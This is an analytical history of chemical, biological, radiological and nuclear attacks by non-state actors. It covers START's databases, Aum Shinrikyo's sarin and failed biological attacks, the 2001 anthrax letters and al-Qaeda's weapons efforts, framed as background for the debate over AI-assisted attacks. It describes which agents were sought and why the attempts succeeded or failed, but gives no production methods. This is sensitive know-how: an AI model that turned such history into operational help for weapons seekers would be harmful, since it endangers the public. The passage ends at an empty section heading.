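# Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks by non-state actors, 1990–2016, and what they imply for AI-assisted attacks

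## What counts as a CBRN attack by a non-state actor

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons harm people with poison, disease, radiation or a nuclear explosion. Governments built nearly all of the powerful ones. A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act under the direction of a government. Since 1990, terrorist cells, cults, rebel armies and people working alone have sought CBRN weapons, and some have used the ones they obtained.

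CBRN attacks by non-state actors have killed few people. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, a report for the terrorism research consortium START at the University of Maryland, counted 593 events in 65 countries between 1990 and 2024. The agents themselves are known to have killed 546 people. The true figure is probably higher, since public reports give no usable death toll for 28 of the attacks, but the known total is surprisingly low for weapons with this reputation.

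START's data count very different kinds of incidents as "events". The cases listed in *From Factors to Actors* (Breiger, Pinson and Ackerman, 2016) include an attempted suicide bombing of chemical tanks at an Israeli port in 2004, mustard gas containers that someone buried by a road in Grozny in 1999 to slow Russian troops, and a 2001 conversation in which someone privately asked a Bulgarian businessman about spent nuclear fuel.

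### Four kinds of weapon

A chemical weapon poisons people who breathe, touch or swallow it. Chlorine damages the lungs, mustard gas blisters skin and airways, and nerve agents such as sarin disrupt the signals that control muscles and breathing. Injury often begins within minutes, though mustard gas takes hours. Victims can carry traces on their clothes and sicken the people who treat them. But the poison does not multiply, and it thins out as it drifts, so the harm stays close to where it was released. About three-quarters of the events in START's data involve a chemical agent.

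Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or other organisms to cause disease. How far the disease can spread depends on the organism. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so the harm from an anthrax attack is largely limited to people who take in the spores, though it may not be clear at first who they are. Smallpox and pneumonic plague do pass between people, so an outbreak of either could spread to places the attacker never visited. Symptoms take days to appear, so the first sign of an attack may be a cluster of patients with an unexplained illness.

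A radiological weapon exposes people to radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The best-known type is the "dirty bomb", which uses an ordinary explosive to scatter the material. The blast may well kill more people than the radiation, whose main effects could be a higher risk of cancer, contaminated streets and a long, expensive clean-up. Most of the damage would be to the affected district and its economy.

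Nuclear weapons release energy from a chain reaction in highly enriched uranium or plutonium. One weapon can destroy the centre of a city with blast and heat and spread fallout far downwind. No non-state actor has set one off. The nuclear entries in START's data, about 3 percent of the total, are attempts to acquire nuclear materials.

Toxins fit badly into this scheme. A toxin is a poison made by a living organism, such as ricin from a plant or botulinum toxin from a bacterium, but it harms people the way a chemical does and doesn't spread from person to person. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans toxins as weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also lists ricin among its most tightly controlled substances. START gives toxins their own label and then sorts each into "primarily biological" or "primarily chemical". This choice affects estimates of how common bioterrorism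 is. By Binder's figures, roughly 130 events involve a biological agent, and the agent was a toxin in 51 percent of them, so counting only germs would cut the total by about half.

Events in which plotters considered more than one type of agent can also be counted in different ways, so analysts can report different totals for bioterrorism from the same records. In 51 events, plotters explored both chemical and biological agents. START counts such an event in both classes, so the published percentages add up to more than 100. For their own statistical work, Breiger and Pinson put each mixed event into a single class, giving priority to nuclear, then radiological, then biological, then chemical.

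Officials and journalists often call CBRN weapons "weapons of mass destruction", a phrase that fits nuclear weapons but not most of the recorded cases. *CBRN Terrorism* (Binder and Ackerman, 2023) explains why: a toxic or infectious substance becomes a viable weapon only when combined with an effective means of delivery, and the larger the intended effect, the more sophisticated and harder to obtain the weapon generally has to be. American federal law also applies the phrase to ordinary bombs and grenades, and prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction.

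### Capability, intent and the steps to an attack

An attack requires someone with both the intent and the capability to carry it out. A group may badly want a nerve agent but have no member who could make one, while thousands of professional chemists have the skill but no desire to use it that way. *CBRN Terrorism* groups the sources of intent into ideological or psychological drivers, practical purposes, and motives internal to the organisation. A group could in principle get a weapon from a sponsor, steal it or buy it, but Binder and Ackerman think it is most likely to develop one itself or attack a facility that already holds dangerous material. The current argument about AI is largely about capability, in particular whether a chatbot can supply skill that a plotter could not have got from a book, a search engine or a recruit.

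START classifies events by how far they progressed, from proto-plots to plots, attempts to acquire an agent, attempted use and use. In a proto-plot, there is no evidence of an actual plan, only of groundwork for one, such as a suspect's possession of a chemical weapons manual or a group's hiring of a scientist with a relevant speciality. An "attack" is an event in which someone used an agent or tried to. A "plot", in the broad sense, is an event that the plotters abandoned or the authorities stopped before that point. Of Binder's 593 events, 284 were attacks and 309 never reached attempted use, so counting every event as an attack would roughly double the number of attacks.

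Plots are good evidence of intent but poor evidence of capability, at least when the police intervene early, because nobody then learns whether the plan would have worked. Abandoned plots can be more informative. Binder suggests that failures may reveal more than successes about what terrorists can do. For example, START identifies 32 plots that the plotters gave up, and in 12 of them the same people lost interest in the CBRN weapon but went on to plan a conventional attack.

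### How researchers built the databases

START's researchers began collecting data because they found little worth analysing. According to START's *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Data Portal*, existing datasets covered too little or recorded too few details, most included cases that nobody had properly checked, and almost none were updated. Most writing on the subject relied on a few famous attacks or on theory.

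*Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced other scholars to START's Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) database, with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. START's project page for the database gives the same number of events but ends the period in 2016. Three years before the paper, Breiger and colleagues had reported 534 cases up to 2015. The total fell while the period grew longer, so START presumably removed or merged some cases on review. POICN's successor, the Violent Non-State Actor (VNSA) CBRN Event Database, continues the same kind of records and is the source of the figure of 593.

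POICN's most useful feature is that it grades each event for credibility. Its compilers first graded every source for competence and objectivity, set aside those that failed, and then graded the event on the sources that remained. An event gets the lowest grade if it has a single source, or several that all drew on the same original report. The middle grade requires two independent sources without a shared bias, and the highest requires three independent sources, or two with opposing biases. In 2016 just over half the events had the highest grade. The rest may not have happened quite as described, or may not have involved a CBRN agent at all.

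START also runs the Global Terrorism Database, which covers more than 200,000 attacks by any method since 1970. It is the natural source for comparing CBRN attacks with bombings and shootings, but it excludes plots. START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) requires that attackers be "out the door", on their way to carry out the attack. Failed attempts therefore count, but planning, reconnaissance and buying supplies do not. Most of the 593 CBRN events would not meet that standard. The database also lacks data for 1993, in a period when CBRN events were becoming more frequent. The original files for that year were lost before START took over the data, and later searches found sources for only 15 percent of the estimated attacks.

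### The rules, and some cases that strain them

START includes an event in the CBRN database if it meets four conditions. The act must be intentional, which excludes industrial accidents. It must involve violence, planned violence or a threat of violence, and damage to property is enough. The actor must be independent of any state. There must also be some sign of an ideological motive, which excludes purely criminal cases.

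START excludes a man who poisons his former employer's customers for revenge because he has no cause, even though he acts deliberately, violently and for no government. Excluding such cases leaves a lot of harm out of the record. A separate START database of criminal cases, still a prototype and mostly limited to 2014–2023, already holds 71 events with 64 deaths and at least 3,180 injuries. Binder looked at individual perpetrators as far back as 1932 and found 12 whose plots each killed five or more people, 203 in all. All 12 had a criminal motive, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. The exclusion makes sense for a study of political violence, but it discards some of the best evidence of what a lone person can do with poison.

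The line between criminal and ideological attacks is also unclear in practice. START keeps 43 events that it labels criminal, because their target or setting suggested an ideological element. But it excludes four of the five toxin attacks aimed at the US president since 2012 because it considers them plainly criminal.

A rebel group that receives chemicals or training from a friendly government still counts as a non-state actor, provided the government does not directly control the operation. This rule can be hard to apply, because governments that arm rebels tend to hide how much they control, and a researcher with only public sources may be unable to tell. Even in a correctly classified case, an attack with materials supplied by a government is weak evidence of what the group could have done alone.

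A hoax letter, with harmless powder and a note claiming it is anthrax, is harder to classify, but the better reading is that it falls outside the CBRN record. It seems to satisfy START's conditions because it threatens violence, but every step that POICN records involves an agent that somebody sought, held or used, or at least laid the groundwork for, and a hoaxer has done none of these. Hoaxes can still qualify for the Global Terrorism Database, whose definition of a terrorist attack includes the "threatened" use of force.

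START also counts throwing a foul-smelling chemical into an abortion clinic as a chemical attack, because the motive is ideological, the act is deliberate and the property damage is real. It lists 22 anti-abortion events, about 8 percent of its 284 events, and all 22 got as far as an attack. An attacker who wants to make a building unusable for a week doesn't need to kill anyone, so cases like this help explain why the count of attacks is so much larger than the death toll would suggest.

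The chemical class is also broad enough to include an attack in Kandahar, Afghanistan, in November 2008, which Breiger and colleagues use as a typical member of one cluster in their data. Two men on motorcycles sprayed acid from water pistols at girls walking to school. Four girls suffered serious burns, and two of them lost their sight. START codes this atrocity as possession of a chemical weapon by religious extremists, though few people would group it with sarin. The motive was also mixed. According to the Afghan government, the attackers confessed that a senior Taliban official had offered money for each girl they injured.

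### What public sources leave out

START used only public material, not restricted government files or interviews with investigators. Its data therefore leave out plots that security services stopped and never disclosed, and nobody outside government can say how many there were.

How much becomes public varies by country. The United States accounts for 21 percent of the events and 35 percent of the identified individuals in START's companion database of perpetrators. Binder thinks the most likely reason for the US lead among individuals is that its courts and press reveal so much, not that it has so many more plotters. The Chinese entries, by contrast, mainly record what officials chose to announce. Of the 24 events, 22 come from 1998, when the government attributed all 22 to one group.

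START codes the agent in each event by what the plotter intended, even if the plotter ended up with something else. Someone who sought a poison gas but obtained only a solid poison is listed under the gas. This is sensible for learning what terrorists want, but it introduces another bias by making the list of agents look more dangerous than the substances people actually had.

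## 1990 to 2000: Aum Shinrikyo and the fear of mass-casualty terrorism

Until the 1990s most specialists thought terrorists had little use for weapons that could kill thousands of people. Brian Jenkins, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, told a committee of the California State Assembly that terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". RAND published his testimony as *Will terrorists go nuclear?* (1975), and the phrase became the field's standard maxim. Miller points out in *Catastrophe Update* that none of the leading groups of the time, such as the IRA and the Red Brigades, had killed in large numbers.

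Jenkins argued that a group that wants a state of its own or a change of government needs supporters, and that mass killing could drive them away. *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (Jenkins, 1976) therefore put a nuclear explosion among the least likely threats and expected hoaxes and minor incidents, which would cause more disruption than danger. Nearly a decade later, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported his view that mass killing with chemical or biological weapons would not serve most terrorists either. American officials similarly assumed that a group might want such a weapon as a bargaining chip but would not use it. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) attributes this account to two former members of President Clinton's National Security Council staff, who called the assumption one of the "hallowed verities" of counterterrorism.

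After the Cold War a rival view, the "new terrorism" thesis, gained ground. *CBRN Terrorism* describes it as combining a claim about intent with a claim about capability. The first was that religious fanaticism and hatred between identity groups were replacing nationalism and Marxism, so the new groups had no broad public to win over and could treat maximum violence as an end in itself. The second was that the Soviet collapse, globalisation and better communications had made CBRN materials and expertise easier to obtain. Anyone who accepted both claims had reason to expect a mass-casualty attack soon. Bruce Hoffman, whom Jenkins had mentored at RAND, challenged the old maxim almost 20 years after Jenkins coined it, and Jenkins later revised it himself to say that terrorists now wanted a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead.

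On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Many analysts took the attack as proof that terrorists had become more willing to cause mass casualties.

### From yoga school to weapons programme

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, was a partly blind acupuncturist who renamed himself Shoko Asahara. According to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*, his teaching mixed Hinduism, Buddhism, Christianity and yoga, and attracted young people disillusioned with materialism. Asahara taught that death could elevate a person's spirit, and used this idea to present killing as a virtue.

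Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that in 1985 Asahara expected an apocalypse that his followers could help avert. Later he held that it was inevitable and that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it on. The last change seems to have followed the parliamentary election of 1990, when Aum spent millions of dollars on its candidates and won very few votes. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* dates the cult's first biological laboratories to March and April of that year, and describes its first attempted attack as punishment for the voters who had rejected the cult.

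By then members had already killed. In late 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. When a friend of the dead man then tried to leave, members killed him. Later in 1989 they murdered a lawyer who represented the families of recruits, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Bleek notes that about a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes themselves. Each crime made it easier for them to commit the next and harder to leave the group.

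### Money, scientists and impunity

Few terrorist groups have had resources comparable to Aum's. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It raised money through donations, course fees, a restaurant chain and a business assembling computers. The cult spent tens of millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

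Aum bought assault rifles and a military helicopter in the former Soviet Union. But *CBRN Terrorism* observes that even with a practically unlimited budget, Aum could not buy a significant CBRN capability on the black market, and its own scientists had to spend years developing one. This counts against the "new terrorism" thesis on capability, because if Soviet CBRN weapons and expertise had been as easy to get as the thesis supposed, Aum should have been among the first to get them.

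Aum's scientists had impressive credentials, but most were young and had little professional experience. A 1995 US Senate staff report lists a former researcher from Japan's space agency, an organic chemist, a physicist and a heart specialist among the recruits. Aum tried to hire Russian chemical weapons engineers in 1994 but failed. The head of its biological programme had studied agriculture and veterinary medicine and then worked towards a doctorate in virology, but the two agents he mainly worked on came from bacteria, not viruses.

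The leaders were also interested in fanciful technologies, including plasma guns that would atomise people and mirrors several miles wide that would float in space. Some of them went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's archive for an earthquake machine. They bought land in Australia, hoping to find uranium, but rumours of a nuclear test there are almost certainly false. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who interviewed imprisoned members, told VICE that their ideas about nuclear weapons were "somewhat fantastical". He found it easier to believe that they had tested sarin on sheep at the site, but he never got access to the Australian police report.

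For years the police left Aum largely alone. Parents complained from 1989 that the cult was kidnapping and assaulting recruits, and it went on seizing former members off the street. Japanese specialists told Senate investigators that this inaction had given Aum what the investigators' report called a "delusion of invincibility". The police were cautious because the Japanese state had persecuted religious movements before 1945, and the post-war constitution protected them from interference. Reader (2012) explains that any move against Aum would have revived memories of that persecution, so officers held back until they could no longer avoid acting.

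### The biological attacks that nobody noticed

In early 1990 Aum members used trucks to spray what they believed was botulinum toxin at two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice the attacks.

That autumn police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land, but Aum's leaders expected a raid to follow and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. Aum resumed work in 1992, now focusing on anthrax, and that year some members travelled to Congo, apparently in search of the Ebola virus. In 1993 Aum released its supposed anthrax from the roof of one of its own buildings in a residential neighbourhood, and later from a truck. Neighbours complained of a foul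 smell. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Aum then went back to botulinum toxin, used it against individuals and a subway station, and failed again.

Through carelessness, several members breathed in the supposed anthrax, and one fell into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but none showed any sign of disease. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never had a harmful form of either organism. He adds that Aum would probably have failed anyway, because its methods at every later stage were crude. Asahara concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

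### Matsumoto and Tokyo

Aum had better results with chemical weapons. It made small amounts of several agents to assassinate individual enemies. Bleek writes that these attempts always failed, although Japanese courts convicted members of killing a man in Osaka with the nerve agent VX in December 1994. Aum made sarin in larger quantities.

On the night of 27 June 1994, Aum Shinrikyo members released sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. They meant to kill the judges hearing a commercial dispute involving the cult. According to Fox News, the wind shifted, and the gas killed people in a nearby apartment building while the judges survived. Local police suspected a resident, Yoshiyuki Kono, who had called for help and whose wife was among the injured.

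Nine months later Asahara's circle learned that the police were planning to raid the cult, and decided to strike first with sarin that the cult's chemists had made in a hurry. During the morning rush on 20 March 1995, five members punctured bags of sarin on five trains on three lines that run through Kasumigaseki, Tokyo's government district. Two days later the police raided Aum's compound near Mount Fuji, carrying a caged canary to warn them of gas.

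The death tolls for both attacks rose over the years. Johnston's chronology of chemical and biological attacks gives the early figures of 12 dead in Tokyo and seven in Matsumoto. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives the official Japanese figures of 13 and eight. The eighth Matsumoto victim was Kono's wife, Sumiko, who died in 2008 after 14 years in a coma. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Sachiko Asakawa became the fourteenth Tokyo victim when she died in 2020, aged 56, after 25 years of severe after-effects. Her death brought the total for the two attacks to 22. The South China Morning Post's *Japan hangs doomsday cult guru Shoko Asahara and six followers* (2018) puts the deaths from all of Aum's crimes at 29.

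The number of injured depends on who counts as injured. Recent reports, including *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary*, a Jiji Press story from March 2026, give more than 6,000 for Tokyo. The Public Security Intelligence Agency gives more than 5,800, the number of people who received payments under a relief law for Aum's victims. The attack severely injured far fewer people, about 50, and temporarily impaired the sight of nearly 1,000 more. Most of the others who sought care had slight symptoms or feared that they had been near the gas. They added to the burden on Tokyo's hospitals, but "6,000 poisoned" overstates the attack's physical effect several times over. For Matsumoto, the agency's method gives 140 injured, about half of Johnston's 270.

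### What former members told Danzig

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) is the fullest account of Aum's programme from the inside. Danzig led the study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. From 2008 his team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row in Tokyo. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons that killed people, and Bleek, who worked on the project early on, believes nobody had questioned the key members in detail about the biological ones. The study's evidence is weak in places because prisoners under sentence of death were recalling events 15 or more years old, and many technical points have no independent record.

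Secrecy shaped the programme from the start. Aum avoided legitimate suppliers of organisms because it feared the police could trace a purchase, so it obtained worse material by more difficult means. Ordinary members helped staff the production sites, often without knowing what they were making. Senior leaders did much of the remaining work, including driving the trucks.

The arrangement kept knowledge within a small circle, but it also left people to judge projects on which they had staked their own standing. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the study's launch, says that leaders often exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara. Nobody in the cult was well placed to correct them. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor who worked on the biological weapons and took part in the murder of the lawyer's family, told Danzig that when he went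 to Asahara in anguish after the killings, Asahara locked him in a small cell for a month with videos of his own sermons. Nakagawa said he never looked back after that. A scientist with doubts about a weapons project probably expected no better a response.

Aum did learn, slowly and by trial and error. Danzig found it striking that the group kept returning to these weapons after so many failures. As a rule of thumb, his team suggested that weapons work takes days for makers of conventional bombs, weeks for chemists, months for biologists and years for anyone attempting a nuclear weapon. Aum's chemists had trained for problems like making sarin, but growing bacteria requires tacit knowledge, a feel for the work that comes only from practice, and the virologist in charge lacked it.

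Aum's leaders shelved their programmes several times in response to occasional police actions, as they had over the land fraud in 1990, even though the study calls Japanese policing of the cult "remarkably lax". Danzig regards the leaders' paranoia as disruptive in itself. Asahara's whims added to the disorder, and Bleek attributes the 1992 restart to them rather than to any outside event. Fear of the police also explains the haste before the subway attack. A less frightened Aum might have waited and made more and better sarin, so the Tokyo death toll is not a reliable guide to the most the group could have done.

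### Two readings of one case

*CBRN Annotated Bib*, a survey of the literature, notes that each side in the argument over CBRN terrorism has claimed Aum as evidence. Kyle Olson, a weapons specialist, gave the alarming interpretation to the US Senate in 1995. He said that Aum had made numerous mistakes and was not very good at making or delivering its weapons, and reasoned that if such people could produce a nerve agent in secret, so could others. Danzig and his co-authors compared the danger from cults and extremist groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers prove harmless "but some chambers are loaded" (quoted in CNAS's 2011 announcement of their study).

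Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argued that if a group with Aum's wealth, staff and motivation could not cause mass casualties with biological weapons, the task must be far harder than many people had claimed. He also doubted that cults are suited to such work, because a paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere is bad for scientific judgement. A later study, *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, similarly concluded that the cult's engineering suffered from unchecked fantasy, self-imposed ideological limits and capricious leadership, which cancelled out the advantage of its wealth.

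Much of this disagreement disappears when chemical and biological weapons are considered separately. Aum made a lethal chemical agent and killed 22 people with it in two attacks, but its biological programme failed and has no known victims. The Tokyo attack is therefore poor evidence of the threat from biological weapons. Rosenau's argument rests on the biological failure, so it offers little reassurance about nerve agents.

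The comparison with ordinary explosives supports the sceptics. In April 1995, a month after the subway attack, Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb. He had one close accomplice and very little money. A group that only wanted to kill as many people as possible would have done better to copy McVeigh than Aum.

It is harder to say what the case implies about a future group. Bleek thinks that Aum's failures owed as much to incompetence as to the difficulty of the work, and a better-run group might be more competent. But the beliefs that made Aum want these weapons also made it worse at producing them. Asahara's followers did not question him when he ordered mass murder, and for the same reason they did not tell him that his anthrax was harmless. A calmer organisation with good scientists would have fewer of these problems, but it would probably also have less reason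 to want an apocalypse. Another group also could not count on being left alone for five years.

Aum also fits the "new terrorism" thesis less well than it first appeared to. The cult had the apocalyptic creed and indifference to public opinion that the thesis describes, but its two best-known attacks had practical purposes. It targeted judges in a lawsuit at Matsumoto and tried to disrupt a police investigation in Tokyo. Its early biological attacks, which hurt nobody, fit the thesis better because their targets were spread across the capital.

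### Other cases in the decade's rise

The Tamil Tigers, an insurgent group fighting for a separate state in Sri Lanka, used poison gas before Aum did. In June 1990 they released chlorine at an army camp in the east of the country, injuring more than 60 soldiers. Some of the gas drifted back over their own fighters. The Tigers had an army to fight and needed to keep the support of the Tamil public, and they did not make gas a regular weapon. Still, the attack was an early exception to the rule that such groups would acquire these weapons only to bargain with them. It attracted little notice abroad, perhaps because it took place on a battlefield.

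The 22 Chinese events of 1998 in START's data rest on much weaker evidence. The government blamed them on a Uyghur separatist organisation in the western region of Xinjiang, but outsiders could not check who was responsible, and the government had an interest in portraying Uyghur separatism as terrorism. Even if every case happened as described, 22 poisonings by one group in one year are closer to a single campaign than to 22 separate decisions to take up chemical weapons. Anyone who reads the yearly totals as a worldwide trend should first exclude these events.

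Some entries for attacks elsewhere are even less certain. Johnston's chronology lists 16 people killed with "chemical grenades" in the Turkish village of Ormancık in January 1994. If the entry is correct, this attack was deadlier than the one in Tokyo, but Johnston identifies the attackers only as "terrorists" and cites no source for it.

### How governments responded to Tokyo

The two former Clinton officials called the attack a "double shock" to Washington, because nobody in the administration had heard of Aum and because the attack disproved the assumption that terrorists would not use such weapons. An FBI official later told Reader that the group had been "completely off the radar screen". The bureau sent agents to academic conferences on religion to learn about Aum, and Reader later found out that they had heard him present two papers.

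American officials soon predicted more attacks. In July 1995 Philip Wilcox, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, told a conference that a barrier had fallen and that similar attacks were now more likely. A Senate subcommittee held two days of hearings on Aum that autumn, at which Senator Sam Nunn said the world had "entered into a new era". In 1996 Congress set up a programme to train police, fire and medical crews in 120 cities to deal with such attacks. Reader writes that by the late 1990s American officials commonly assumed future terrorism would be chemical and biological.

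A few specialists objected at the time. Marie Chevrier and Raymond Zilinskas doubted that one attack had changed so much. In 1999 David Rapoport went further, calling the new emphasis a mistake and a waste of money and arguing that security planning should still centre on guns and bombs. Reader describes such critics as a largely marginalised minority.

Japan responded more narrowly, tightening access to materials for chemical weapons and passing a law that placed Aum under surveillance, subject to review every three years. The cult's successor organisations still exist. Shoko Egawa, a journalist who had long reported on the cult, complained in WWRN's *Japan's leaders learned little from '95 gas attack, some say* that officials had treated the attack as a crime to solve and gave little thought to the next emergency. Aum changed attitudes to religion more deeply, ending the post-war consensus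 that the state should keep out of religious affairs.

After al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people with hijacked airliners on 11 September 2001, the same two Clinton officials came to believe that Aum had shifted American strategy in a way that left the country unprepared for that attack. Reader thinks they may be right, and that preparing for another attack like Aum's probably drew attention away from hijackings and bombs.

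## 2001 to 2005: the anthrax letters, al-Qaeda and the forecasts of worse

Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Boca Raton, Florida, died of anthrax on 5 October 2001, less than four weeks after the 11 September hijackings. Someone had posted anthrax spores to news organisations in September, and two more letters, to the Democratic senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy, followed about three weeks later. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) counts 22 anthrax cases that autumn, five of them fatal. The Associated Press's *FBI's anthrax investigation was flawed* (2014) lists the other four victims who died as two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. The politicians and the broadcaster named on the recovered envelopes all survived.

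The disruption went far beyond the 22 patients. Workers in protective suits cleaned postal facilities, Capitol buildings and private offices, and reports of suspicious white powder multiplied. Mauroni (2026), who was a Pentagon analyst in 2001, recalls in *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax* that mail reached desks there a few weeks late. He also recalls that many people suspected al-Qaeda, with little reason beyond the attacks of the month before. The letters praised Allah and threatened America, which encouraged this suspicion.

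### The case against Bruce Ivins

The FBI came to believe that an American scientist had sent the letters. It first pursued Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and paid millions of dollars to settle a lawsuit. Investigators then concentrated on Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent about two decades at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and had helped the FBI examine the letters. Ivins killed himself in July 2008. PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* notes that prosecutors said they had been drafting charges against him. In February 2010, after more than 10,000 interviews, the Justice Department closed the case and concluded that Ivins had acted alone, though no court had tested the evidence.

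In the scientific part of the case, FBI contractors checked samples submitted by laboratories for four mutations found in the anthrax from the letters. According to CIDRAP's *NRC*, eight of the 947 samples tested had all four mutations, and all eight reportedly traced back to a single flask in Ivins's laboratory. Prosecutors presented this match as their strongest evidence.

The FBI had asked the National Research Council to review the science. The council's committee found that the genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from the flask but did not prove it. Some of the mutations might have arisen independently elsewhere, and the FBI had not seriously explored that possibility. The FBI's instructions to laboratories were also too loose to ensure that all the samples were comparable. The committee's chair, Alice Gast, told the Associated Press (2011) that the evidence was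 consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated".

Three years later, the US Government Accountability Office's *Anthrax* (2014) reached a similar view. It found that the genetic tests were generally sound, but that the contractors had not worked out how much statistical confidence to place in the results. Neither review tried to decide whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI replied to the first review that the whole investigation, not science alone, had settled the matter.

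Other people at Fort Detrick had access to the flask, so even a perfect genetic match to it would not have identified the attacker. The case against Ivins was circumstantial and relied on evidence such as his unusual night-time hours in the laboratory. His lawyer continued to insist that there was no evidence he did it. The FBI's conclusion that Ivins was responsible is plausible, and there is no stronger case against any other suspect, but it is more accurate to attribute that conclusion to the FBI than to state it as fact.

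### Why an insider is a different problem

If the FBI is right, the deadliest biological attack in START's records was the work of an insider, someone whose job gives legitimate access to dangerous materials, facilities or skills. Aum spent years and a fortune but apparently never possessed a harmful strain of anthrax. Ivins had access to one through his job, along with equipment, colleagues to learn from, two decades of practice and a reason to be in the building at night.

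It is uncertain how much of that expertise the letters required. The National Research Council's committee found no scientific basis for estimating the time or skills involved, and KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011) reports that the committee disputed the FBI's claim that only Ivins had the necessary knowledge. But anyone else with that knowledge would also have been a specialist. The case is little guide to what a member of the public could do, with or without a chatbot, because the sender had probably already solved the problems that defeated Aum.

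An insider could kill more people than the five who died from the letters. The first letters advised the recipients to take an antibiotic, and the later ones announced that they contained anthrax, which suggests that the sender wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible. Investigators suspected that Ivins wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine programme he had worked on for much of his career. A sender with that motive needed to frighten people but didn't need to kill many of them.

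Protection against insiders depends heavily on employers and colleagues. Police can watch for a stranger who tries to acquire a dangerous organism, but a scientist who already works with one doesn't need to acquire it. In 2002 Congress tightened the rules for laboratories and required background checks on people with access to the most dangerous organisms. The government also spent heavily on biodefence research after the letters, which gave more people access to these organisms. It is hard to say whether the checks reduced the risk more than the larger number of insiders increased it.

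### Al-Qaeda's search for weapons

Al-Qaeda had a biological programme in 2001, though nobody has shown that it was connected to the letters. Some of the best evidence comes from a computer that Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled and described in his Atlantic article *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004). In a 1999 memo found on it, Ayman al-Zawahiri, a surgeon who became Osama bin Laden's deputy, told a colleague that al-Qaeda had become aware of the destructive power of these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. American officials had been giving such warnings since the Tokyo attack, and so had helped draw attention to the weapons among people who might otherwise have ignored them.

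Al-Qaeda's programme began with a budget of a few thousand dollars, a tiny fraction of Aum's, and had few trained people. Midhat Mursi, an Egyptian better known as Abu Khabab, taught recruits about explosives and poisons at a camp in Afghanistan and tested poisons on dogs. Zawahiri first turned to Abdur Rauf, a Pakistani government microbiologist, for the biological work. Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army officer with an American degree in biological sciences, took over in 2001. The 9/11 Commission reported that he spent several months trying to grow anthrax at a laboratory near Kandahar.

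Bin Laden said in 1998 that acquiring such weapons to defend Muslims was a religious duty. In November 2001 he told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent, but no evidence of this has emerged. In 2002 his spokesman, Sulaiman Abu Ghaith, asserted a right to kill four million Americans, half of them children, in return for Muslim deaths. The fullest religious argument came from a Saudi cleric, Nasir al-Fahd, who ruled in 2003 that Muslims could use weapons of mass destruction if they could not repel their enemies by other means. He based this partly on the principle that Muslims may treat an enemy as the enemy has treated them. Saudi authorities arrested Fahd that year. He withdrew his rulings on television, but because he was a prisoner, this is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

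These justifications fit poorly with the "new terrorism" view of groups as having no audience to consider. Al-Qaeda wanted Muslims to regard mass killing as lawful retaliation, which suggests that its leaders still worried about how other Muslims would judge it. Aum's leaders made no comparable effort to persuade outsiders.

The programme lost its safe haven when the United States invaded Afghanistan in October 2001. In November an air strike killed Mohammed Atef, the military chief who had received Zawahiri's memo, and in December Malaysian police arrested Sufaat when he returned home. Abu Khabab survived until an American strike in Pakistan killed him in 2008. A US presidential commission on intelligence concluded in 2005 that the biological work had been further along than American agencies had believed before the war. In the same period, Western governments also worried about programmes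 that did not exist.

How close Sufaat came is still unclear. The National Research Council's committee learned late in its review that investigators had tested samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. Some samples gave inconsistent traces of DNA from the strain used in the letters, but nobody could grow anthrax from any sample. The evidence is thin, and contamination might explain it. The committee wanted a fuller review that included the classified files, which its members had not seen.

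### Plots that leaders called off or redirected

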